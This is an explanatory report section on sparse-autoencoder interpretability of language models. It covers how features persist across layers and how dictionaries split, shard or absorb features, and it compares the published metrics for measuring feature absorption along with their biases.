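*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung et al., 2026) fitted affine maps to predict a later layer's residual stream from an earlier layer's. It used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, and layers four, six or eight apart in Gemma 2 9B. The maps explained a large fraction of the later layer's variance, and in Gemma the fraction was smaller for layers further apart. Ordinary SAEs at later layers therefore use part of their dictionaries to represent information already present at earlier layers.

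When Poduval and colleagues trained the later SAEs only on what the affine maps failed to predict, the decoder directions overlapped less. In Pythia-1.4B with 80 active latents per token, the average cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.222 to 0.189. This is clear evidence that information carries over between layers, but it doesn't show how. An affine map can stretch and rotate directions as well as copy them, so the result is equally consistent with persistence, amplification and linear drift.

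### Carried along or made again?

To find out what a layer contributes, we need to look at its attention and MLP outputs separately. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) did this for Gemma 2 2B in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, they searched for the nearest decoder direction in three other dictionaries, for the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. A close match only in the earlier stream suggests that the layer passed the feature on. Close matches in both the earlier stream and the output of a block (attention or MLP) suggest that the block processed the feature. If only a block's output has a match, the feature is probably new. If nothing matches, the method can't explain where the feature came from.

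They checked these categories by recording which of the matched latents fired on the same token. Up to about layer 5, many latents had no active predecessor. From layer 16, the share of latents with an active predecessor only in the earlier residual stream grew, and after layer 18, the share with one only in the MLP output shrank. Most features in the late layers of Gemma 2 2B thus appear to be carried over from earlier layers rather than newly created. Balcells and colleagues had found the most turnover in late layers, but they studied GPT-2 and used a much stricter criterion.

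The categories don't match the four causes one to one. A "processed" latent could reflect amplification or joint building. A "newborn" latent could be an old feature that the MLP has relayed along a new direction, because its cosine similarity with the earlier latent would be low.

Laptev and colleagues subtracted matched predecessors at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether the later latent still fired. Removing the nearest match switched it off far more often than removing a random choice from the five nearest, so cosine similarity does pick out causally relevant latents. Removing one predecessor also had a weaker effect when others were active. If that holds for predecessors in the residual stream specifically, it counts against pure amplification, in which the MLP's contribution should vanish along with its input. However, the same pattern would appear if the ablation missed a copy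 of the feature.

The copies also mattered for steering. To suppress scientific topics in generated text, the team started with ten latents and added their matches at other layers. Weakening matched latents across many layers worked better than weakening only the original ten.

The single-token study ablated latents for single words in seven combinations of model and SAE family. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, this lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than ablating comparison latents did. In Gemma 2 2B, the drop was 13 to 30 times larger in the last quarter of the layers than in the first. If the feature simply persisted from layer to layer, the drops should be roughly equal, because subtracting a vector at layer 2 also removes it from layer 20. Later layers may amplify the feature, or they may restore it from another copy after an early ablation. The averages also compare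 different latents at each depth, and late ones may have a more direct influence on the output.

Early ablations had 4 to 16 times the total effect of late ablations on later layers' readings of the word. Much of this difference arises because more layers follow an early ablation. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it, while one in the last quarter has about three.

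The results also depended on the dictionary. With Llama Scope, the word's rank at the ablated layer stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of latents, compared with 62–71% with Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. Either other latents at the same layer made up for the loss, or the Llama Scope latents contributed little in the first place.

### What does cosine matching miss?

Matching by direction fails if related latents at neighbouring layers point in different directions. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for such cases between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. They collected triples of a latent in the residual stream after layer 7, a latent in layer 8's MLP output, and a target latent in the stream after layer 8 whose activation depends on the first two being active together. They found 262,735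 candidate triples by running the model on 20 million tokens.

For each candidate, they removed the MLP latent's contribution wherever both it and the earlier stream latent were active. The effect counted as strong if the target's activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations, and 38,125 triples met this threshold. In 88.0% of those, the target's decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the decoder directions of both other latents. With a cut-off of 0.4, the share was 62.1%.

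The result was weaker between layers 21 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The team tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 candidates and found 12,139 strong triples. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of these triples and below 0.4 in 18.9%. Ranking by the cosine between MLP latent and target would have recovered 68.2% of the strong triples, so direction is a much better guide in this model, or at least among its top candidates.

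A strong triple shows that an MLP latent changes a target, but the target may be a new feature rather than a copy, so the 88.0% is not the rate at which cosine matching misses copies. In GPT-2, for example, Balcells and colleagues found a latent for Estonia that almost never fires unless two latents at the previous layer both fire, one for the Baltic region and one for certain place names. A target like this copies neither, so a low cosine with both is expected. Droste and colleagues suggest that the MLP creates a new feature in triples where its latent and the target have a high cosine.

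The selection also leaves out features that persist without the MLP changing them, which are the copies cosine matching should find most easily. Removing an MLP latent has no effect on such a feature, so the triple never counts as strong. The count also covers triples, so one target can appear many times, and it includes MLP latents that suppress their target. To measure the rate of missed copies, one would first have to establish by other means, such as co-activation or a probe, that pairs of latents carry the same feature, and then count how many pairs have a low cosine.

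A smaller experiment by the same team comes closer to separating the causes. They ablated latents in the stream before the MLP and measured the effect on latents in the MLP's output. In 3,765 of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs (91.9%), ablating the stream latent reduced the MLP latent's activation by at least two standard deviations. Many of the MLP's contributions therefore depend on features already in the stream, as both amplification and drift require. But these pairs were the strongest candidates, and the experiment doesn't distinguish an MLP latent that carries the same feature onwards from one that computes something new from it.

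## Why does one dictionary spread a feature over several latents?

Copies within one dictionary arise in the SAE's training. Persistence and drift can't explain them, because all the latents in a dictionary describe the same vectors at the same layer. The copies follow three patterns, which differ in what the latents write and when they fire.

| Pattern | What the latents write | When they fire |
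|---|---|---|
| Splitting | the same feature, often with something specific added | each on a part of the cases that a reader can recognise |
| Sharding | nearly the same decoder direction | in different contexts, which may have nothing to do with the feature |
| Absorption | a specific latent also writes the general latent's direction | the specific latent fires on some cases, and the general latent is silent there |

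Chanin and colleagues detected the split between lowercase "l" and capital "L" with a k-sparse probe, a linear probe that may use only k latents. A second latent raised the probe's F1 score for "starts with L" by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. A second latent barely changed the score for "starts with N", so that feature had not split. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

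### Absorption lowers the training loss

Absorption is harder to notice, and it follows directly from the loss. For example, a parent feature, "starts with S", has direction p, and a child feature, "short", has direction c. The directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. The parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with the parent. The activation vector is therefore p on 20% of inputs, p + c on 5%, and zero on the rest.

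The dictionary a reader would want has one latent for each feature. It reconstructs every input exactly, with an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents per input. Each active latent has an activation of 1, so the average sum of activations, which the loss penalises, is also 0.30.

A different dictionary also reconstructs the inputs perfectly, but with fewer active latents. The parent's latent has the encoder p − c, which produces 1 on the input p and 0 on the input p + c. The child's latent detects c as before but outputs p + c. Only one latent now fires on "short", so L0 falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.

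Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss also falls along the way from one dictionary to the other. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with encoder p − δc for the parent's latent and decoder c + δp for the child's. On the input p + c, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ and the child's at 1, and together they write

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

for every δ. The average sum of activations is 0.20 + 0.05(2 − δ), which falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

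Their proof lets the child's decoder column grow longer as δ increases, while trainers usually fix its length at one. With that constraint, the child's latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to write the same vector, and the average becomes

0.20 + 0.05(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)).

The sum falls from 0.30 to about 0.27. The saving is smaller, but the sum still decreases at every step, so gradient descent can move steadily from the readable dictionary to the absorbing one. L0 drops only at the end, when the parent's latent stops activating.

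No other dictionary can improve on 0.27 here. If every decoder column has length one, the activations must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild, which is 1 for p and √2 for p + c. Full absorption reaches this minimum, so training longer or using a better optimiser wouldn't remove the absorption.

The same saving in activations can explain splitting. Suppose the model represents both a word's first letter and whether it is capitalised. Separate latents for the letter and the capitalisation need two activations per word, while "lowercase l" and "capital L" latents need one. Every L-word starts with one or the other, so the general L latent has nothing left to fire on and disappears. In absorption, the specific latents cover only some of the examples, so the general latent remains but doesn't fire on those.

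### The four-feature experiment

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial 50-dimensional vectors built from four perpendicular features. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently of one another, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent per feature.

The team then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, keeping feature 1's overall rate at 5%. The SAE now learned the absorbing dictionary. The decoder direction of feature 0's latent was still correct, but its encoder had a negative component along feature 1, so the latent did not fire when feature 1 was present. The decoder direction of feature 1's latent combined both features' directions. The latents for features 2 and 3 did not change. Inspecting only the decoder directions would reveal nothing wrong with feature 0's latent, because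 the fault is in its encoder.

The SAE kept the independent features in separate latents because feature 1 often appeared without feature 0. A merged latent would wrongly add feature 0 to those inputs, and no latent could subtract it because activations can't be negative. The separation also depends on the SAE having only four latents. With a fifth, it could in principle use one latent for inputs that contain both features and the two separate latents for inputs that contain only one, which would lower the sum of activations even when the features are independent.

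Features in a language model also vary in strength. When the team varied the strength of feature 0, the parent's latent no longer went completely silent:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent writes the two directions in a fixed ratio. If its decoder has length one, an activation of 1.27 supplies all of the child's direction and about 0.78 of the parent's, and the parent's latent supplies the rest. When the parent's strength is only 0.75, the child's latent already supplies slightly too much, so the parent's latent stays off. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. A test that checks only whether the parent's latent fires will miss most of it, because an activation of 0.12 counts as firing.

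Absorption can happen even when the child feature sometimes appears without the parent. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent's latent still dropped to 0.67 on inputs with both features. The absorption was weaker than with full dependence because a merged latent makes errors on inputs where the child appears alone.

Absorption can also occur without a penalty on activations. A BatchTopK SAE has no such penalty and instead keeps a fixed average number of latents per input. The team set this average to two and trained an SAE on 12 features, consisting of a parent present on 40% of inputs, a child present on 60% of those, and ten independent features present on 15% each. An average input therefore contains 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 features, slightly too many for each to have its own latent. Merging the parent into the child's latent lowers the average number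 of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit, and the SAE learned to do this.

### Which latent knows that "short" starts with S?

In the four-feature experiment, the merged latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the parent's direction, but the similarity can be much lower in a real dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, latent 1085 fires on "short" in place of latent 6510, the general "starts with S" latent. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually fires on the words that activate it. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by its alignment, so the stronger activation roughly offsets the weaker alignment, and the contribution for "short" is about the same as for other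 S-words.

In the ablations by Chanin and colleagues, removing latent 1085 lowered the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

This alone doesn't show that the spelling component matters, because latent 1085 writes many other things about the word "short". When the team removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the ablation, the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model's ability to identify the first letter thus depends on the component along the probe direction, which makes up only about 1.4% of the decoder direction's squared length.

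None of the pairwise similarity tests would connect these two latents. Their decoder similarity is about 0.07 (0.6 × 0.12) if they share only the probe direction, and their co-activation and causal similarity are zero if they never fire together. Finding the copy required a probe for the feature and an ablation on a word where the general latent did not fire. "Short" is a single example, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

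### When does a family collapse into one latent?

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a family of specific features, such as apple, banana and pear, collapses into one latent for their shared direction, fruit. They calculate how strong the sparsity penalty must be for this collapse to reduce the loss.

Let v be the family's shared direction and r_i the direction peculiar to member i, all perpendicular and of length one. Each active member adds v + αr_i to the activation vector, where α measures how much members differ from the family. With k members active, the vector is

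x = kv + α(r_1 + … + r_k).

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. One option is a latent for every member, with decoder v + αr_i. This reconstructs x exactly with k latents and costs λk. The other option is a single latent for v. It fires at strength k and leaves out the individual parts, whose squared length is α²k, so it costs α²k + λ. The two costs are equal when

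λk = α²k + λ, which gives λ = α²k / (k − 1).

Above this boundary, the shared latent gives a lower loss. With α² = 0.25, the boundary is 0.50 for two active members and 0.33 for four, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of active members, k, grows. With only one active member, the shared latent never gives a lower loss, because both options use one latent and the member's own latent reconstructs it without error.

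The two meanings of absorption fall on opposite sides of this boundary. A member latent that writes v + αr_i is like the "short" latent, which writes "starts with S" along with its own content. Absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense therefore occurs where the members keep their own latents and the general one becomes unreliable, whereas in the HiPACE sense the general latent remains and the members lose their own latents. A reader would find it clearest to have one latent for v and one for each r_i, but that arrangement takes k + 1 latents to reconstruct x exactly. This is always one more than the member latents need, so this loss never favours it.

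Zhang and colleagues also distinguish the two notions and say that their boundary doesn't predict that general latents will skip cases. They link the skipping to the penalty on activations, but it also occurred in the BatchTopK experiment, which had no such penalty.

Their main test of the boundary covered 30 combinations of family size and α², with 20,000 artificial inputs each. They computed both costs for each input and recorded the penalty at which the shared latent had the lower cost on half of the inputs with two or more active members. The formula, using the most common k, was off by at most 5.3%. This shows that the most common k can stand in for the whole range of k, but the test involved no trained SAE, so it doesn't test what SAEs learn.

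Trained TopK SAEs switched within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. The other four settings all had families of 16, and there the SAEs kept a shared latent alongside latents for the individual parts. TopK SAEs have a fixed budget of active latents instead of a penalty per latent, so the formula applies to them only by analogy.

The evidence from a language model is mixed. The team used public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and families of nouns from WordNet, a database that lists words with their subtypes. They preregistered a prediction that words in a family would share the same strongest latent less often as the family's estimated boundary rose, with a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower. The measured correlation was +0.41. Family size explained most of it, because words in small families are more likely to share a strongest latent by chance, and the correlation was close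 to zero after correcting for this.

They then used 50 families to develop another measure: how much better the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction than they match its members' own directions. Controlling for family size, this measure's correlation with the estimated boundary was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They fixed the procedure and applied it to new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Correlations were weaker for families with randomly swapped members.

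This is good evidence that the dictionaries reflect real families. It is weaker evidence for the boundary, because with family size held constant, the estimate depends almost entirely on α². The finding is then just that dictionaries favour the shared direction more in families whose members are alike. The two layers also needed different definitions of the shared direction. Adding the shared direction to the residual stream at layer 6 raised the category word's score by a median of 0.0523, and so did adding the members' directions. The intervention therefore can't distinguish a general latent from specific ones.

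### Latents that share a decoder direction

Sharding is easier to detect than absorption because the latents have nearly the same decoder directions. Zhang and Wang define two latents as redundant if their decoder similarity is at least 0.7, and they search for such pairs in more than 600 SAEs. To check whether decoder similarity reflects meaning, they compare the latents' written labels for 95,206 pairs. Labels are more alike when decoder similarity is higher, but the rank correlation is 0.42, so the measure is informative but far from exact.

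One argument is that the sparsity penalty removes duplicate encoders but not duplicate decoders. Two latents with the same encoder always fire together at the same strength, so the sparse autoencoder can replace them with one latent that writes the sum of their decoder directions. This gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent. If two latents share a decoder direction but never fire together, merging them doesn't lower the penalty, because each input that activated one of them would still activate one latent at the same strength.

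Absorption lowers the loss but sharding leaves it unchanged, so something else must push an SAE towards sharding. Zhang and Wang suggest that the cause is the penalties on dead latents that many trainers add to make unused latents fire. Splitting one direction across several narrow latents satisfies such a penalty without making reconstruction worse.

The argument about encoders has a gap when the decoders match as well. With decoder columns of length one, a latent that replaces two identical ones must fire twice as strongly, so the sum of activations stays the same. An SAE that penalises this sum has no incentive to remove exact duplicates, though a TopK SAE does. This may help explain why duplicates turned up when Zhang and Wang checked where redundant latents fire. They matched redundant pairs with pairs of similarly active latents whose decoder similarity was below 0.3:

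| Where the two latents fire | Redundant pairs | Dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| almost entirely separate positions | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| one mostly within the other's positions | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| nearly the same positions | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| partial overlap | 34.9% | 16.7% |

Only the pairs that fire at separate positions are candidates for sharding. Separate firing is weak evidence of sharding unless the decoders also match, since most unrelated latents also fire separately. Zhang and Wang describe the nested pattern as compatible with absorption, but that is true only of partial absorption. In full absorption, the general latent does not fire where the specific one does, so the two would count as separate. A pair like latents 6510 and 1085 would not appear among the redundant pairs.

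The clearest case of sharding comes from a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Latent 41902 fires on "the", and latent 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". The cosine similarity between their decoders is 0.74, but between their encoders it is only 0.21. In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Both contexts signal that a noun is coming, which is presumably what the shared direction encodes.

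Zhang and Wang then checked whether the two directions have the same effect. They took 18 unfinished phrases, such as "The committee's primary", where neither latent fired on the last word, and added each decoder direction at that word with equal strength. The score for "aim" as the next word rose by an average of 0.56 with one direction and 0.61 with the other. The pair raised the score by 0.47 more than control latents did. The team had chosen "aim" after exploratory work and tested only that word, so the result shows one shared effect but not whether the latents are interchangeable.

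A language model also judged, in two passes, the contexts of the redundant pairs that fired separately. It classed 15.8% of these pairs as recognisable subtypes of one category in both passes. For just over half, it found too little evidence to assess both latents in at least one pass. In one pair, the first latent fires on "they" and the second on "he" and "she". This is splitting by the definitions used here, because a reader can see how the latents divide third-person pronouns.

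In the HiPACE model, two member latents with decoders v + αr_1 and v + αr_2 have a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + α²), which is at least 0.7 whenever α² is below about 0.43. A search for redundant decoders will therefore also find specific latents that each merge a general feature with a modest amount of their own content. At a similarity of 0.74, "the" and the possessives could be such a pair.

### Why are the most active latents affected most?

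Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance as its share of the summed activations on an input, averaged over inputs. Activity is very uneven. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fire most often account for 7.8% of the total, even though the dictionaries contain thousands of latents.

Redundancy is rare overall and concentrated among the dominant latents. Among the most dominant quarter of latents, between 0.2% and 3.8% belonged to a redundant pair, depending on the SAE's design. Latents in this quarter had more redundant partners than the average active latent in 71.5% of SAEs, and 1.64 times as many in the median SAE. In standard ReLU SAEs, 26% of the ten most dominant latents had a redundant partner within the top quarter. Small models had the worst cases. For a one-layer model trained on children's stories, up to 29% of the top quarter belonged to redundant pairs, compared with at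 most 10% for GPT-2 small.

These results exclude latents that never fired in the test sample. The top quarter had the most redundant pairs in 72–83% of SAEs without these latents and in 45–67% with them, depending on the similarity cut-off. Zhang and Wang attribute the difference to dead latents that stay close to their random starting directions. That can't be the full explanation, because random directions in a space of 768 dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7. Excluding these latents is still sensible, since a latent that doesn't fire can't contribute to an explanation.

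The concentration persisted among SAEs with similar L0, so uneven sparsity doesn't explain it. Redundant pairs in the top quarter had an average encoder similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.66 in the other quarters. Dominant latents that write the same direction therefore tend to respond to different inputs, as sharding predicts.

The reason this happens more among dominant latents is untested. One plausible explanation is that reconstruction error sums squared distances over all inputs, so a strong, frequent direction leaves the most error to remove. An extra latent that captures this direction more precisely in some contexts then lowers the loss more than a latent devoted to a rare feature. Sharding also makes the feature look less important than it is. If four latents divide its activity equally, each has a quarter of its dominance, and ranking latents by activity places all four below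 the feature's true rank.

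## How is absorption measured?

A latent that has lost cases to absorption looks normal wherever it fires, so measuring absorption requires examining the tokens where the latent should fire but doesn't. Chanin and colleagues designed a test that collects these tokens for the 26 first-letter features and checks whether another latent carries the feature on them.

### The first-letter test

The test handles one SAE and one letter at a time, using words that form a single token:

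1. Train a linear probe on the residual stream to recognise words that start with the letter.
2. Find the letter's main latents by k-sparse probing. Train a second probe on the SAE's latents, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights near zero, and rank the latents by weight. Then fit probes that may use only the top latent, the top two, and so on. Keep adding latents while each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
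3. Collect the test words that the residual-stream probe gets right but on which none of the main latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
4. On each of these words, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if each latent were ablated.
5. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the residual-stream probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

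The result is a share of all the words that the probe gets right:

absorption rate = cases of absorption / the probe's true positives.

Suppose the probe correctly recognises 100 words that start with S, and the main latents miss 15 of them. On 10 of the 15, a single latent passes both conditions in step 5, so the absorption rate is 10/100 = 10%. The test treats the other five as ordinary misses, perhaps because the strongest latent leads by only 0.4 or has no component along the probe direction. The main latents have a recall of 85% on the 100 words, and absorption accounts for two thirds of the shortfall.

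Step 4 would normally require a separate run of the model for every latent on every word. The team instead used integrated gradients, which estimates the effect of removing a latent by adding up the output's rate of change along a path from a baseline to the actual activation. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back to its output, so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the model's answers.

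### Where do the thresholds come from?

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and each falls within a range that gives similar results. The ranges are 0.01 to 0.05 for the rise in F1, above 0 and below 0.05 for the cosine, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in effect.

The cosine threshold is easy to compute but is a weak filter on its own. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, where roughly one random direction in nine has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The required lead in effect is a much stricter test, which the "short" latent passed easily.

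The F1 threshold decides what counts as splitting and what counts as absorption. Suppose the main latents fire only on correct words and cover a share r of them. Their F1 score is then 2r/(1 + r). If one more latent covers all the remaining words, F1 rises to 1, a gain of

(1 − r) / (1 + r).

This exceeds 0.03 only if the remaining words make up about 6% of the total. A latent that takes over 10% of a letter's words from the general latent can therefore join the main latents as a split, while one that takes over 5% may count as absorbing them. The general latent has the same kind of gap in both cases. This report defines splitting by whether a reader can recognise the parts, but the test uses size instead.

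### What did the test find?

Chanin and colleagues ran the test on the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption was more common in the wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. Both results fit the explanation that absorption reduces the number of active latents. The pressure to do so is greater when L0 is low, and a wide dictionary has room for more specific latents that can activate in place of a general one.

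In an undated blog post, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák reports that the absorption rate fell from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445 in dictionaries of about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A version for last letters produced a similar curve.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested. Some were TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, so absorption doesn't require a penalty on activations in language models, just as it didn't in the BatchTopK experiment on artificial data. The absorption rate varied widely between letters, and different SAEs absorbed different letters, but the researchers saw no obvious trend across layers.

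### Why does it stop at layer 17?

The test prompt ends with a line such as "dog has the first letter:", and the model answers at the colon. Attention therefore has to move the spelling information from "dog" to the end of the prompt. Chanin and colleagues traced this in a sample prompt and placed it at around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. In later layers, ablating a latent at "dog" has almost no effect on the answer, because attention has already moved the information. The absorption rate there would be close to zero for any dictionary, so the team used only layers 0 to 17.

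Even in those layers, the rate is probably too low. The test doesn't count a main latent that fires very weakly as a miss, so it leaves out all partial absorption. It also leaves out cases where two latents carry the feature equally, because neither leads the other by 1.0. A later layer that restores the spelling information from another copy could also shrink the measured effect. The team wanted to establish that absorption happens, and a conservative count was enough for that.

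### Scoring by projection

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, replaced the ablation with a measure of how much of the probe direction each latent writes. If latent i has activation f_i and decoder direction d_i, and p is the probe direction scaled to length one, then

contribution of latent i = f_i (d_i · p).

Let M be the total contribution of the main latents, A the total from the absorbing latents, and T = a · p the amount of the probe direction in the residual stream itself. A word gets a score above zero only if the probe classifies it correctly, M is less than T, and A/T reaches a set minimum. Its score is then

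A / (A + M).

The final score is the average over all the words the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench reports one minus this average, so a higher value on its charts means less absorption.

In the four-feature experiment's example of partial absorption, the parent's latent supplied 0.22 of the parent's direction and the child's latent supplied 0.78, so the score with partial credit is 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22) = 78%. The original test would detect no absorption because the parent's latent fired.

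The projection score works at every layer and allows several latents to share the absorption. It also takes fairly little compute, about 26 minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card after 33 minutes of preparation.

With this score, any latent pointing slightly towards the probe can count as absorbing. Karvonen and colleagues list settings with a minimum share of 0, a minimum cosine of −1 and no effective limit on the number of absorbing latents. Suppose 50 unrelated latents with random directions are active, each as strongly as a main latent whose cosine with the probe is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, about 25 of them will have a positive cosine with the probe, averaging 0.017. Together they contribute 0.42, and the main latent contributes 0.6. The other 25 cancel most of this 0.42 in the stream, but the score leaves them out. If M falls even slightly below T, the word scores 0.42 / (0.42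 + 0.6) ≈ 41% without any absorption. Real latents aren't random directions with equal activations, but the example shows why the score needs a minimum cosine.

As in the original test, absorption at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B still fell as L0 rose and grew with dictionary size, though only slightly for one of the seven designs. Karvonen and colleagues trained all sizes on the same amount of data, so some of the growth could come from the larger dictionaries being less fully trained. Patterns in Pythia-160M were substantially different, which the team attributes to small models representing concepts such as spelling less robustly. If so, a score from a small model partly reflects the model rather than the SAE.

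### Do the two versions agree?

A projection shows that a latent writes the feature's direction, but the model may not use what the latent writes. Dvořák compared the projection and ablation approaches on a different property, whether a word is capitalised. The projection version found a single dominant absorbing latent in 12% of the 130 candidate words in which the main latents left a gap, compared with 3% when random directions replaced the probe. The ablation version found none in 727 candidates on Gemma 2 2B and 273 on Gemma 2 9B.

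The larger model answered 91% of the capitalisation questions correctly, so the zero isn't due to the model being unable to do the task. The ablation version also detected absorption for spelling at the same layer. Dvořák suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents, and that the projection version wrongly counts this as absorption. The effect is small and concerns one property, so it is stronger evidence that the two versions can disagree than that the projection version generally overreports absorption.

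The ablation version has its own bias, because its rate partly measures how well the prompt gets the model to do the task. When Dvořák varied the prompts so that the model's accuracy on first letters rose from 53% to 97%, the ablation rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0%, even though the latents hadn't changed. The projection rate stayed at around 60%.

### Mean and full absorption

Recent papers usually report two projection scores, mean absorption and full absorption. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the definitions in detail:

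| | Mean absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Main latents | contribute less than the stream contains | all silent (activation below 10⁻⁸) |
| Absorbing latents | up to three | one |
| Minimum cosine with the probe | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Minimum share of the stream's projection | 40% combined | 40% |
| What a qualifying word adds | the fraction A / (A + M) | 1 |

Each score is averaged first over the probe's true positives for each letter, then over the letters for which the probe's F1 exceeds 0.6. The definitions predate 2026. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports both scores, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts a SAEBench results file from April 2025 that lists them for each letter.

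Mean absorption and full absorption can differ greatly for the same SAE. On a public SAE for Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi measured a mean absorption of 66.1% and a full absorption of 17.0%. The main latents in this SAE usually fire, but other latents supply much of the feature.

Full absorption can also be higher than mean absorption, as it was at an L0 of 60 on GPT-2 for all four designs that Dalili and Mahdavi tested. This is possible because the two metrics use different cosine thresholds, so an absorbing latent with a cosine of 0.06 can count towards full absorption but not towards mean absorption. Chanin and colleagues found that most absorbing latents have cosines of about 0.05 to 0.15, so mean absorption's threshold of 0.1 probably excludes many real cases.

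Averages also hide large differences between letters. The Hugging Face file covers a dictionary of about 33,000 latents at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average full absorption of 13.3%. The score is 0% for Q and X, 34% for S and 59% for O, so the main latent for O does not activate on more than half of its words. This average weights all letters equally, although the probe correctly classifies only 181 words for Q and 2,892 for S. Pooling all the words gives 15.6%, which is also far below the score for O.

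The effect of L0 isn't settled either. In the GPT-2 experiments, mean first-letter absorption rose with L0, from 11.6% at an L0 of 60 to 23.1% at 240 for TopK SAEs, and from 9.1% to 32.4% for BatchTopK SAEs. Earlier work on Gemma 2 2B found the opposite, possibly because more active latents allow several to contribute to a feature at once, which affects the mean score but not the original test. But full absorption also rose for BatchTopK SAEs, so this can't be the whole explanation.

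Even the ranking of SAE designs can differ between studies. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, than in TopK SAEs at layer 5 of GPT-2. Dalili and Mahdavi, however, found higher mean first-letter absorption in Matryoshka SAEs at layer 7.

### From letters to concept families

Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test to ten families of 4 to 16 members each: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They replaced the spelling prompts with ordinary text containing the members, and trained a probe for each family on GPT-2's activations. They then tested, for example, whether the latents that detect weekdays in general still carry that feature on "Tuesday", or whether a more specific latent does. They kept the same thresholds.

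At an L0 of 120, the three standard designs had mean family absorption of 46–55%, compared with 22–38% for first letters, so absorption is not confined to spelling. Full absorption was similar for families (25–30%) and letters (21–35%), so the difference comes mainly from cases where the main latents still fire. The figures are noisy; for TopK SAEs, mean family absorption had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over three random seeds.

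The boundary between splitting and absorption also matters more here. A dictionary with a separate latent for each country has clearly split the feature. But a latent for a country that makes up 2% of the examples may raise F1 too little to be included among the main latents, so the test can count it as absorbing the feature.

### What does a low score show?

A low score shows that, for the features tested, few words meet the criteria for absorption in one dictionary. It is weak evidence about features for which nobody has labelled examples. Every version of the metric starts from a probe, and a word is not counted if the probe fails on it. First-letter labels are easy to get, and the probes for them are good. For a feature like deception, a researcher would first have to decide which texts contain it, and a poor probe could make a poor latent look reliable.

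*looking for feature absorption automatically*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to find absorption without labels. It searched Gemma 2 2B for pairs of latents that never fire on the same token but have similar effects on the latents of a later SAE. The method didn't work. Some pairs were unrelated, and others fired together when given a suitable prompt. Pairs of single-word latents, such as "Barack" and "Obama", would also meet the criteria without any absorption. Convincing examples of absorption appeared at both high and low similarity, so high similarity didn't identify them.

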